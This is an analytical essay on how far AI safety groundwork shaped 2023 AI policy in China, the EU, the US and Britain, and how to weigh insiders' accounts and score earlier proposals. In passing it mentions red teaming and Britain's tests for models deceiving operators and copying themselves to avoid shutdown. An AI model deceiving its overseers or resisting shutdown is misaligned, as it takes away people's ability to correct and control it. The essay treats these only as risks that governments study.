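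China's response is good evidence on whether governments would have acted anyway. Its government had little exposure to the AI safety community, yet it drafted binding rules within months of ChatGPT's release. It was also faster than the United States or Britain, neither of which had binding rules on chatbots by then. But China had made its own preparations. Its 2021 rules had created a registry where companies must file details of their algorithms, and regulators reused it for generative AI. Sheehan thinks this kind of tool makes each new regulation easier to develop. China's example therefore counts against the claim that governments needed the AI safety community, but it somewhat supports the claim that preparation in general helps.

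The Chinese rules suggest a distinction between a policy's methods and its targets. The commenter noted that China required red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its failures. American safety researchers had popularised such tests, but the commenter thought it more likely that testing is just common sense for a government that wants to prevent misbehaviour. A reply added that the Chinese standard defines misbehaviour differently and does not focus on catastrophes. So Western governments would probably have arrived at testing without the groundwork, though they might not have tested for the same things.

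China is a poor guide to what Western governments would have done without the groundwork. The Communist Party had its own strong motive to control what chatbots produce, and no Western government would have copied its rules. Public opinion also differs. Lawfare cites a KPMG survey in which 69% of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans.

China also had some groundwork in place. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, describes a 2021 paper by Wen Gao, the only scientist to have led the Politburo in a study session on AI. Gao and his co-authors warned that an AI able to improve itself would by default lead to catastrophe. That September, an expert committee under the science ministry called for AI to stay under human control at all times. Even so, Sheehan judges that extreme risks remained a marginal concern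 in Chinese policy until ChatGPT.

They became less marginal afterwards, partly through contact with the West. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, published a paper on extreme risks with Hinton and Bengio. That month Xi Jinping introduced principles for AI governance that repeated the call for human control. In July 2024 the party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI safety, in a passage that also covers disasters and biosecurity. This fits the idea that the community's arguments changed what governments worried about, even in China. But the evidence is weak, because Chinese scientists could also have become worried by watching the models improve. Sheehan also points out that China had other reasons to sign the Bletchley declaration, such as being included in international talks on AI.

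### The European Union

The EU is even better evidence than China on whether governments would have acted anyway. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, mostly as a product-safety law for the single market, and it would almost certainly have passed in some form. ChatGPT may even have put it at risk. An EU adviser wrote in an opinion piece for Fortune (2024) that generative AI "nearly undid" the Act, after years of talks mostly about narrower systems.

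It's less clear whether anyone would have covered models like GPT-4. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, say that ChatGPT's popularity surprised legislators and the European Parliament's June 2023 text was the first to take general-purpose AI fully into account. Such systems are hard to fit into a law that sorts AI by its intended use.

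But EU governments had already taken up the subject. Sidley's *EU Council Publishes Changes to Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal*, a law firm's note, records that Slovenia, which then chaired the member states' negotiations, proposed an article on general-purpose AI on 29 November 2021, a year and a day before ChatGPT. France's proposal of May 2022 went further. According to the New Statesman, it would have required providers to document their systems, meet standards that included avoiding bias, and give information to companies building on their models. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, adds that the member states' position of late 2022 applied some of the high-risk rules to these systems but left the hard questions to the Commission.

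This is not a strong argument that the content owed nothing to the AI safety community, because the community was active in Brussels. In its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), dated 4 August 2021, less than four months after the Commission's draft, the Future of Life Institute asked legislators to consider the full range of AI's risks, including future ones. Jones (2022), in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*, reported the French proposal under the heading "France backs major FLI position" and said the institute had pushed for the change since the first draft. Organisations often use their newsletters to take credit, so this shows that the institute was asking for the change before France proposed it, but not that the institute influenced France.

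Other people wanted the same thing for other reasons. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, announced a brief arguing that the Act must not exempt general-purpose AI. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, was among the experts behind it, and more than 50 people and institutions signed it. With campaigners like these in the debate and ChatGPT in the news every day, the EU would probably have put some duties on general-purpose models even if the Future of Life Institute had said nothing.

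Those duties might have looked more like the French proposal, with its paperwork and its standards on bias. The final Act's extra tier for models trained with the most computing power makes most sense if danger grows with a model's capabilities, as the AI safety community usually believes. That tier is the part of the Act most likely to have been missing without the groundwork, though company lobbying and national industrial interests shaped it too.

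The EU comparison is weak evidence about timing. Having a draft on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT may have saved months, but the fight over those provisions held up the talks in November 2023 and may have added months.

### The American Blueprint

The commenter who suggested China also thought that without people worried about extinction, the Biden administration's actions would have more closely resembled its October 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

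Without the groundwork, the administration would plausibly still have acted, perhaps at around the same time, but the content would have been different. The same White House wrote the Blueprint and the executive order about a year apart, and much of the order continues the Blueprint's work on discrimination, privacy and workers. The alternative order might have looked roughly like the actual one without its sections on dual-use foundation models.

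But the comparison is seriously flawed because the groundwork was already there when the White House published the Blueprint. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, and others from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology had moved into the White House or its science office. It partly attributes export controls from that same October to them, and reports that key officials grew more concerned about human-level AI after ChatGPT. So the difference between the Blueprint and the order shows what attention did when groundwork was available, but not what it would have done alone.

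| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Much groundwork on extreme risks | Blueprint, October 2022: discrimination, privacy | Executive order, October 2023: the same topics plus weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Little groundwork on extreme risks | Chinese rules, 2021–22: recommendations, deepfakes | Chinese draft, April 2023: accuracy, political content, discrimination |

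No American or European government saw ChatGPT without people around to talk about extreme risks, so there is no direct comparison. The closest case is China's draft rules of April 2023, and the requirements Sheehan lists don't mention extreme risks. But this is a single case from a very different country.

The order's definition of a dual-use model is another clue to what the groundwork contributed. Two of its examples concern weapons and cyberattacks. Security officials worry about these as part of their job, and could easily have thought of them once someone showed them a capable chatbot. The third example, a model that evades human control through deception, is much more specific, and the AI safety community had been writing about it for years.

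### Britain's change of direction

Britain's policy changed more and faster than America's. At the end of March 2023 the government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It left AI to existing regulators, gave them five general principles to apply, and proposed no new law for the time being. Seven months later Britain hosted a summit on the risks of the most powerful models. The same prime minister was in office throughout, so a change of government can't explain the change in policy.

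ChatGPT alone can't easily explain the change either, because it had already been out for four months when the white paper appeared. Officials may have written most of the paper earlier and had no time to revise it. If not, something that happened after March must have mattered, but there are too many possibilities to single one out. Ministers had time to absorb GPT-4, the pause letter gathered signatures, and the heads of the leading labs signed the statement on extinction. Groundwork contributed to some of these, but the British case alone isn't enough to separate its effect from the rest.

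The new institute's plans are more informative. SammyDMartin, a commenter on Barnett's post, quoted its aim of testing for "abilities and tendencies that might lead to loss of control", such as deceiving operators and replicating without help. The commenter pointed out that the government was spending money on this before anyone had seen a case of the deception that theorists feared. A government can learn from the news that chatbots invent facts. But the idea that an AI might copy itself to another computer to avoid being shut down had to come from somewhere else, because nobody could have learned it from using ChatGPT in 2023.

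*2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and *The Matrix* probably made it easier for politicians to take the subject seriously, and sceptics argue that everybody already knew about killer machines from these films. But the films had been around for decades without leading to any tests, and it's hard to see how they would have led a minister to set up a programme for measuring whether language models deceive their operators.

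The change in Britain was also limited. One of Barnett's critics called the Bletchley declaration very vague and thought it barely mentioned control. ORF notes that the government published the outcome of its consultation on AI governance the February after the summit. That outcome kept the white paper's reliance on existing regulators. Concern about extreme risks led to a summit and an institute, but companies still had no new law to follow.

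### A world where ChatGPT reassures people

The counterfactuals so far have assumed that ChatGPT would alarm politicians. Another commenter thought this assumption relied on hindsight, and described a 2023 that seemed just as easy to imagine, in which ChatGPT convinces people that AI is helpful, safe and easy to control, and politicians want the benefits sooner. Respected scientists won't say in public that AI could cause extinction, because there is little analysis to back them up. AI companies play down the risks, and Britain holds a summit on innovation instead of safety.

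If that's what would have happened, the groundwork had an enormous effect on action as well as content. Parts of the story are believable. Before ChatGPT, the G7 had talked about AI mainly in terms of its benefits. The innovation summit even took place, in Paris in February 2025, when models were considerably stronger than in 2023 and the groundwork was still there, so a government can evidently see powerful AI mostly as an opportunity.

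But some governments would probably have worried about AI even without the groundwork. China's regulators found plenty to dislike about chatbots without any help from people worried about extinction. The EU had a law half written, and campaigners on present-day harms were asking it to cover these systems. It is much more plausible that governments would have worried about fake videos, privacy, jobs and discrimination, with hardly anyone in office talking about losing control of AI. The Bletchley summit probably wouldn't have happened, or would have been about something else.

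### Which effect has the best support?

The best-supported effect is on the content of policy. Governments adopted some concerns peculiar to the AI safety community, which nobody could have picked up from using a chatbot, while China's early response lacked them. Without the groundwork, the executive order would probably have included less on loss of control, and Britain's institute would probably have tested for different things or not existed. The evidence hardly supports a stronger claim, since the American and British cases have no clean comparison and the Chinese one is so different. The effect was also mostly on what governments studied, tested and asked companies to report, and the EU's extra tier is the only likely example of a lasting legal duty. Some of the influence may also have come from arguments that people made during 2023 and could perhaps have worked out then without the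 groundwork.

The community's groundwork probably didn't have a large effect on whether governments acted on AI. China and the EU had both begun regulating AI before ChatGPT, and the White House was already working on AI and civil rights. These governments had no obvious reason to lose interest just as the technology became famous.

Nobody knows whether the groundwork made governments act sooner. It could have saved months by giving officials people to call and text to copy, but none of the comparisons here includes a similar government that did the same thing later without it. This gap is unfortunate because, in a crunch period lasting only months, the effect on timing could matter more than the other two effects.

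## How far can the accounts of people involved be trusted?

Comparing governments reveals little about what happened inside any one of them. Most of the evidence about that consists of accounts from people involved, most of whom have something at stake. People who spent years on the groundwork would like it to have mattered, and their opponents often have their own reasons to say it did.

### One episode, three stories

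The LessWrong discussion *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* took place about seven months after ChatGPT's release. Its participants gave very different accounts of the same period.

The person who started the discussion described a failure to prepare. They asked why nobody had written "battle plans in the basement of the pentagon", and imagined a decade in which the community had trained media spokespeople, written slogans and placed a generation of allies in key government jobs. A second participant rejected the premise and credited 20 years of groundwork with producing sympathetic press coverage, famous signatories for the extinction statement and British funding for safety research. The third account came from the Center for AI Safety researcher who had moved into outreach during 2022, a move someone praised as "successfully betting on future trends before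 they became obvious".

The three accounts agree on most of the facts and differ mainly in what they compare 2023 with. That year looks bad compared with a world where a campaign was ready to launch, but good compared with the years when hardly anyone respectable talked about extinction. The second participant conceded that people who think only strict international treaties would be enough could reasonably call 2023 a complete failure.

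Hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were, probably affects the first story most. In an experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew how an event had turned out put the chance of that outcome at 59% on average. When the experimenters then asked them to judge it as if they didn't know, the average fell to 49%. People may show this bias even if they aren't trying to look good. According to *Can knowledge of election results change recall of our predictions?*, the evidence that motives cause the bias is generally weak, and knowing the result may make an earlier judgement harder to recall.

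The original poster of the thread wrote that the need for public outreach seemed "so obvious in retrospect". A commenter pointed out that the community could have prepared for many other futures that never came. The original poster agreed and added a warning about hindsight to the top of the post.

The bet of 2022 is open to the same doubt, since people remember those whose worries proved right and forget those who worried in other years. But the researcher's case doesn't rest on memory alone. The Center for AI Safety ran a competition for short arguments about AI risk in mid-2022, and the date of that competition doesn't depend on anyone's recollection.

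The second story looks more like self-serving attribution, which means crediting yourself with successes and blaming circumstances for failures. In *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain*, participants rated themselves more responsible for good outcomes than for bad ones, whether they acted alone, with a partner or in a group. *The attribution of success when using navigation aids* describes research in which people showed the same bias when judging members of their own group. That group bias matters because almost everyone in the thread talks about what "we" did.

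The participant who credited the groundwork added that all this had happened despite the public relations catastrophe of FTX. The participant thus treated the successes as the community's own work and the scandal as an outside obstacle, even though FTX's founder was the best-known effective altruist. The participant could still be right about the groundwork, but someone who explains events this way would probably have said the same thing if the groundwork had done very little.

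Admissions of failure deserve more trust because they make the speaker's own side look worse. One example is the lab employee's regret that the community didn't have more "huge asks" ready. Another insider knew of someone who had been gaining influence in the US government but quit because the community had so little to ask the government for. The lab employee also thought their own plan of privately advising decision-makers had gone pretty well, but said outsiders wouldn't see much evidence of it. That may be true, but nobody else can check it.

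People involved in the 2022 competition also made some useful admissions. An organiser said that nearly all the entries were "not very good", although some of the ideas were used later. One prize-winner had not noticed any policymakers using language like that in their own more original entries. This check was informal and could miss text shared in private, but similar language is the right kind of evidence to look for because it is a specific trace that influence would have left.

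Self-criticism can also exaggerate a group's importance. *What just happened*, a later LessWrong retrospective, argues that the community set out to make AI safer and mostly pushed the world the other way. One commenter went further and said the community had advanced AI's capabilities more effectively than anybody else, which still puts it at the centre of events. Another commenter asked how anyone was assessing the counterfactual. The same question applies to more favourable accounts of the community's influence.

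### The president and the film

Narrative bias is the tendency to believe an explanation because it makes a good story. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed something close to it with a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate. Most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The extra detail makes the story fit better, so it feels more probable.

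The best example from 2023 is an Associated Press story on the executive order, *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), in which officials described how Biden's interest in AI had developed. His cabinet and his science advisers had each discussed AI at two meetings. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. He had also watched *Mission: Impossible — Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine, at Camp David. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if Biden hadn't already been worried, he "saw plenty more to worry about".

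Two days later, Fortune (2023) reported that the film's villain had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated* collected similar headlines, including one saying Biden had apparently started taking AI seriously after seeing the film. Its author, Drezner, found that none of these stories had any information about the order beyond the original AP report. The dates don't fit either, because the film opened in July 2023, two months after Biden had met the heads of the leading AI companies.

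The rest of the officials' account is more believable, though they had an interest here too, since a curious and far-sighted president reflects well on his staff. They said Biden thought the government had acted too late on social media and told them to move faster than usual, and that his worry about fakes led him to make labels and watermarks a priority. That explains the order's provisions on labels and watermarks well, but not why companies had to report on models that might help to make weapons or evade human control. Reed and his colleagues said nothing to the AP about think tanks. Biden may have cared most about fakes while other people supplied the sections on dangerous models.

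### People who can't describe their part

Many of the people best placed to know what happened can't talk about it. An OpenAI employee argued on LessWrong that outsiders underrate the community's work in Washington because they can't see how it contributes to successes such as the executive order, and the people doing it have to keep quiet. In the thread about preparation, someone who had worked in Washington said they knew 10 to 20 people in AI policy fairly well and had met perhaps 100 more. Most had started before 2022. This person offered to answer only questions that wouldn't identify anybody.

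Public testimony comes mostly from people outside government, and may understate the effect of advice given inside it. But officials' silence is not evidence of either success or failure, because an official who achieved nothing would be just as silent as one who wrote much of the order.

Former officials sometimes give their accounts after the events, when they have new reasons to be careful. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) draws on records from freedom-of-information requests to show how Jason Matheny brought Ben Buchanan into the Biden White House from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the think tank Matheny had founded. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President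 Biden and the senior White House staff". An official accused of serving outside interests would say that whether or not the think tank's ideas had shaped his advice. The newspaper itself cautions that donors often support people who already agree with them, so a shared employer doesn't show who influenced whom.

### Critics and journalists

Politico published the best-known investigations of the community's influence. The first, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023), reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a foundation funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It paid the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that it had effectively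 created in 2022. Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation in the Senate each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or send fellows to particular offices. One senator's office said its fellow had little involvement in AI policy, and an aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on a law about chips and science. Politico checked the reply about screening against an August 2022 document, in which Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophes. Open Philanthropy also wrote there that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview, so both Horizon and its critics could cite the document.

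The investigation has strong evidence of who was working where, but weaker evidence of what the fellows changed. On the second point, it cites a web page that said fellows would help draft legislation, and photographs of two of them at one of Schumer's forums.

Politico's second investigation, in December 2023, was about the RAND Corporation's part in the executive order. Schreckinger (2023) interviewed the reporter, Brendan Bordelon, in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*. Bordelon had found that RAND staff shaped parts of the order, and he had obtained a recording of other employees worrying about the think tank's work on AI. He saw nothing unusual in officials moving to a think tank that advises the government. He was more concerned about their links to a movement with ties to the top AI companies, and about how much money the movement was spending.

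RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, defended the work as normal for a think tank. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes him as saying that RAND does research and shares it with policymakers. RAND also said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Senator Ted Cruz later called this an attempt to minimise RAND's role, but RAND had conceded a lot about its part in causing the policy. An AI researcher, whom Liberty Nation quotes from Politico's report, said that helping the White House to write up its own priorities is technical assistance, but "serving as the initial recommender for key provisions" is influence. By RAND's own description, some of its work was influence in this sense.

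Critics, like insiders, can gain from overstating influence. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, one of Politico's main critical voices, co-wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and feared that Congress would give AI only one burst of attention and direct it at the wrong risks. A powerful, well-funded rival would help explain why his own agenda was losing ground. Cruz wanted to discredit Biden's order, and in his letter to RAND (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) he presented the order as part of a campaign to censor Americans. David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, said in Fortune (2025) that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had reshaped the American debate. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. The two countries differ in so many other ways that the poll is almost no evidence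 of what one foundation's spending did.

Insiders and their opponents often agree that the groundwork was powerful, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the conclusion suits both sides. People who deny the influence have motives too. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, one sceptic thought the community would be tempted to claim credit for ideas that films had already spread, but also admitted to not wanting "to take the ego hit" of having been wrong about AI safety for years.

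Retellings add their own exaggeration. A few days after Politico's first investigation, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in a newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence" across Washington. Critics in the original article complained that the arrangement was hard to see, but the reporter had found many of the fellows' jobs listed on Horizon's own website. Some critics' testimony is also missing. Bordelon said policy experts who disliked the focus on extinction were reluctant to say so publicly because Open Philanthropy funded so much of the field.

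### How much should each piece of evidence count?

Researchers can weigh these accounts using process tracing. For each piece of evidence, they compare how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Only the ratio between the two matters, so evidence that would probably turn up either way provides almost no support for the claim, however sincere the witness.

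Take the claim that groundwork shaped the executive order's rules on dangerous models, and suppose that a researcher starts with even odds, or 50%. The numbers here are invented. If the claim is true, an insider will say "we mattered" with a probability of 0.9. If it is false, the insider will still say so with a probability of 0.7, because of the biases above. The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability if true ÷ probability if false)

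The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29, so the insider's account moves the odds from even to about 1.29 to 1. The probability rises only slightly, from 50% to 56% (1.29 ÷ 2.29).

Now suppose the researcher finds a draft dated before the order, and a distinctive passage from it reappears in the final text. The probability of this might be only 0.3 even if the claim is true, since officials rewrite things and drafts get lost. If the claim is false, the probability is perhaps 0.03. The finding is therefore 10 times as likely if the claim is true, which raises the odds from even to 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%.

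| What the researcher learns | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insider says "we mattered" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% |
| An insider free to speak makes no such claim | 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% |
| A dated draft reappears in the final text | 0.3 | 0.03 | 91% |
| A search finds no such draft | 0.7 | 0.97 | 42% |

With these numbers, an insider who declines to claim credit is more informative than one who claims it. This doesn't apply to officials who have to keep quiet. They would be silent whether or not there was influence, so their silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence either way. Failing to find a draft is only weak evidence against influence, since most influence leaves no draft behind.

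It would take about nine insiders' accounts to provide as much evidence as one draft, and only if the insiders had formed their opinions independently. Members of the AI safety community read the same forums and socialize together, so nine of their accounts may provide little more evidence than one. The commenters who told Barnett that the policies of 2023 hadn't come about on their own were giving this kind of testimony.

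The draft's strength as evidence depends on the 0.03 probability of a chance match, which assumes that the passage is unusual. Many people wanted companies to test their models, so a sentence about testing could easily appear in two documents by coincidence. If the probability of a chance match were 0.15, the ratio would be 2 and the result only 67%. A chance match also becomes more likely as more proposals circulate, including forgotten ones. Even a perfect match would be evidence only about the order's content.

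### Which documents would help?

The nearest thing to the draft in the example is in Cruz's letter, where he says that Biden's order includes all six policy recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to Congress. Alstott testified on 19 September 2023, less than six weeks before Biden signed the order. By then the White House had been holding meetings on AI for months, and Alstott used to work there. He may have been recommending what he already knew was coming, or what RAND had already sent to the White House. The match is some evidence that RAND and the White House thought alike, but it can't show who had the ideas first.

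The executive order contains no licensing scheme for advanced AI, although Alstott had earlier circulated a detailed plan for one. On 19 April 2023 he emailed the plan to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. RAND confirmed to Politico that he had sent the email. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley did propose a licensing scheme later that year, but they could have got the idea from OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had also urged Congress to require licences.

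Both of Alstott's documents also date from after ChatGPT's release. They show what people with existing contacts could do once politicians were interested, but not that the text was ready beforehand. RAND's grants from Open Philanthropy came after the release too. Open Philanthropy lists $5.5 million in April 2023 for a policy training programme and a research fund. It lists another $10.5 million in October, the month of the order, and says part of that went to a graduate school and a centre for research on China. These grants may have helped RAND respond to the surge, but neither is groundwork in the strict sense.

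| Document | What it could show | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy drafts from before November 2022 | Whether usable text existed before the surge | Only those that the writers published |
| Alstott's licensing plan, April 2023 | Which ideas reached Congress early | Politico described it |
| Alstott's testimony and the final order | How closely the two match | Yes |
| RAND's drafts for the White House | Whether RAND's wording came first | Known mainly through Politico's reporting |
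| Lists of RAND's meetings | Who spoke to whom, and when | Cruz asked RAND for them |
| Grant records | When money arrived, and for what | Yes |
| Papers on Buchanan's hiring | Who brought whom into government | The Washington Examiner obtained them |
| White House drafts and emails | Where each provision came from | Not before 2030 |

Cruz asked RAND for a detailed account of its work on the order, and the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) notes that he also asked for lists of meetings. His motives were partisan, but a neutral historian would want the same records.

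White House files would be better still, because they should show which provisions officials had already planned when outsiders' drafts arrived. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can request Biden's papers from January 2030, five years after he left office, but a president can keep confidential advice closed for up to 12 years.

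## How many earlier proposals were never used?

Historians may one day be able to use White House files to trace each provision of Biden's order to its source, but they would learn only about the ideas that succeeded. To find out how well advance preparation works, someone also has to count the proposals that governments ignored, and most of those are in old reports that few people have a reason to reopen.

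### Two hit rates

One way to judge groundwork is to take the measures that governments adopted and ask what share of them someone had prepared in advance. Another is to take the prepared proposals and ask what share of them governments adopted. The two rates sound alike but can be very different. Here is an invented example with 100 proposals:

| | Adopted | Not adopted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
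| Prepared in advance | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Not prepared | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

In this example, governments adopted 8 of the 80 proposals that had groundwork behind them and 2 of the 20 that did not. Both adoption rates are 10%, so preparation made no difference. Eight of the ten adopted measures (80%) had groundwork behind them only because 80% of all the proposals did.

Only the second rate shows what people can expect in return for preparing. If each proposal takes a year of someone's time, a 10% rate means ten years of work for every measure adopted. Whether that work caused the adoption depends on how the unprepared proposals did. If there had been 200 unprepared proposals instead of 20, and governments had still adopted two, the unprepared rate would have been 1%, a tenth of the rate for prepared proposals. The first rate would still have been 80%.

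Accounts of 2023 usually start from the executive order or the Bletchley summit and work backwards, which gives something like the first rate. Calculating the second rate requires a list of proposals fixed before the outcome was known. Such lists exist. For example, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to propose cybersecurity reforms, tracks the adoption rate of its own proposals. The bottom row of the table is harder to fill in because nobody keeps a list of ideas that received no work.

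### A list from April 2020

Two and a half years before ChatGPT, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) made ten numbered recommendations to help outsiders check what AI developers claim about the safety, security, fairness and privacy of their systems. The 59 authors included people from OpenAI, Google, Intel and many universities, as well as from centres that study extreme risks, such as the Future of Humanity Institute, so the recommendations came only partly from the AI safety community.

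Several of the recommendations are more modest than their short names suggest. The one on third-party auditing is for a coalition to create a task force to research how to conduct and fund audits, not for audits to be compulsory. The one on measuring computing power is for one or more labs to estimate, in great detail, how much a single project used. Only the last of the ten, on computing power for academics, is aimed directly at governments. Most of the others are addressed to AI developers, so a government could adopt them only by requiring, funding or encouraging work the authors hoped companies would do anyway.

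This count covers only the ten recommendations, because anyone who searches a long report for matches after the event will find some. For example, elsewhere in the same document, the authors say that cloud companies already check who their customers are and could extend these checks to cover misuse of AI. Biden's order told the Commerce Department to propose rules under which cloud companies would report foreign customers who train large models. That is a good match, but it doesn't count here because the suggestion isn't one of the ten recommendations.

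### Scoring the ten

In the table below, a recommendation counts as adopted if at least one American, British or EU measure from 2023–2024 does most of what its wording describes, or got companies to promise it. It counts as partly adopted if the measures cover only part of it or apply to different people. The American provisions come from the text of the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), and from the July 2023 company commitments, *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023). The European ones come from the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Union, 2024).

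| Recommendation of April 2020 | Score | Provision behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A task force should research how to conduct and fund third-party audits | Partly | Order, section 4.1: an initiative to create guidance for evaluating and auditing AI. Britain's institute tests models from outside the companies |
| 2. Developers should run red teaming exercises and share best practices | Adopted | Order, sections 4.1 and 4.2: guidelines, and a duty to report results. AI Act, Article 55: adversarial testing of the most powerful models |
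| 3. Developers should pilot bounties for finding bias and safety problems | Adopted | July commitments, point 4: bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses |
| 4. Developers should share more information about AI incidents | Adopted | AI Act, Article 55: developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the authorities |
| 5. Standards bodies should develop audit trail requirements for safety-critical AI | Adopted | AI Act, Article 12: high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically |
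| 6. Developers and funders should support interpretability research | Partly | July commitments: companies promised to advance such research. The order has no matching instruction to funders |
| 7. Developers should build, share and use privacy-preserving tools, with common standards | Partly | Order, section 9: guidelines for federal agencies and a research network |
| 8. Industry and academia should develop security features for AI chips | Absent | The order mentions secure enclaves once, in a definition |
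| 9. At least one lab should measure a project's computing power in great detail | Partly | Order, section 4.2: reporting duties above set amounts of computing power |
| 10. Governments should fund much more computing power for academics | Adopted | Order, section 5.2: a pilot of the National AI Research Resource. Britain committed £300 million to a similar scheme |

That makes five adopted, four partly adopted and one absent.

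Some of these scores are debatable. A strict scorer could reasonably mark the recommendation on incidents down to "partly". Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to report incidents to a broad audience, with a neutral third party collecting and anonymising the reports that companies would rather keep private. Under Article 55, in activeMind.legal's copy, the information goes to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, who need not pass it on to other developers. The American order also planned a central repository of errors that AI causes in health care, which is closer to that proposal but covers only one sector.

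The proposal for audits could be rated as more or less used. In July 2023, companies committed to outside oversight, but Fortune (2023) pointed out that the commitments didn't say who would do the auditing. A state institute that tests models goes further than a task force that researches options, but it doesn't settle how a private auditing industry would pay for itself, which was a large part of the task force's purpose.

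Computing power is the oddest case because the government put the measurement to use without the research that was supposed to make it reliable. The order made companies report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a company near that threshold has to count its operations. The 2020 recommendation by Brundage and colleagues was about how to count them, and they said they did not advocate requiring comprehensive reports from everyone. The order counts all operations equally, which can mislead because AI chips work with numbers at several levels of precision, and an operation on 8-bit numbers needs different hardware from one on 64-bit numbers.

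The missing recommendation concerns secure enclaves and similar features. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer that protects data even if an attacker controls the rest. Phones have them, but in 2020 the specialised chips for training AI generally didn't. Both the commitments and the AI Act cover model security in general terms, but neither calls for this kind of hardware.

Any such scoring depends on judgement. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, argue that no way of scoring policies is free of value choices, and that the best remedy is to make those choices visible. They also warn that commercial language models give different scores depending on the prompt, so using an AI to do the scoring wouldn't remove the problem.

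### How the count changes under stricter rules

| Rule | Recommendations that pass |
|---|---|
| Any trace at all, including "partly" | 9 of 10 |
| Adopted, as defined above | 5 of 10 |
| Adopted, ignoring voluntary promises | 4 of 10 |
| A legal duty on companies, in effect by late 2026 | 2 of 10 |

The third rule excludes bounties because the companies only promised them. The last rule excludes academic computing, which is a little unfair, since nobody asked for a legal duty there. Audit trails fail because, although the logging rule is law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties on high-risk systems, so companies don't have to comply yet.

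Only red teaming and incident reporting remain under the strict count. Both are required by Article 55 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025 and covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk. If EU negotiators had dropped the systemic-risk tier in late 2023, the strict count would have been zero.

Between 20% and 90% of the ten proposals succeeded, depending on what counts as success. About half seems fair if success means that governments took up the ideas, and 20% is fairer if it means that the ideas became binding rules that lasted. If the ten were a random sample of all the proposals people had prepared, five successes would fit a true rate anywhere from about 20% to about 80%.

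The report's proposals are not a random sample. It was limited to mechanisms that its authors had expertise in and for which a 2019 workshop had found concrete next steps. The report is also easy to find today because its authors were well connected, and some worked at companies that governments later consulted. Choosing it brings back some of the survivorship bias that a fixed list was meant to remove. A fairer test would draw proposals at random from everything published on AI policy before November 2022, and would probably find that a smaller share were used.

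### Proposals that left little trace

The windfall clause is one earlier proposal that went unused during the surge. In 2019, Cullen O'Keefe, who also worked on the 2020 report, and several co-authors proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donating a significant part of any extremely large profits. The promise would cost almost nothing at first, and if most companies made it, each would gain something from the others' success and have less reason to race. Biden's order, the July commitments and the AI Act contain nothing like it.

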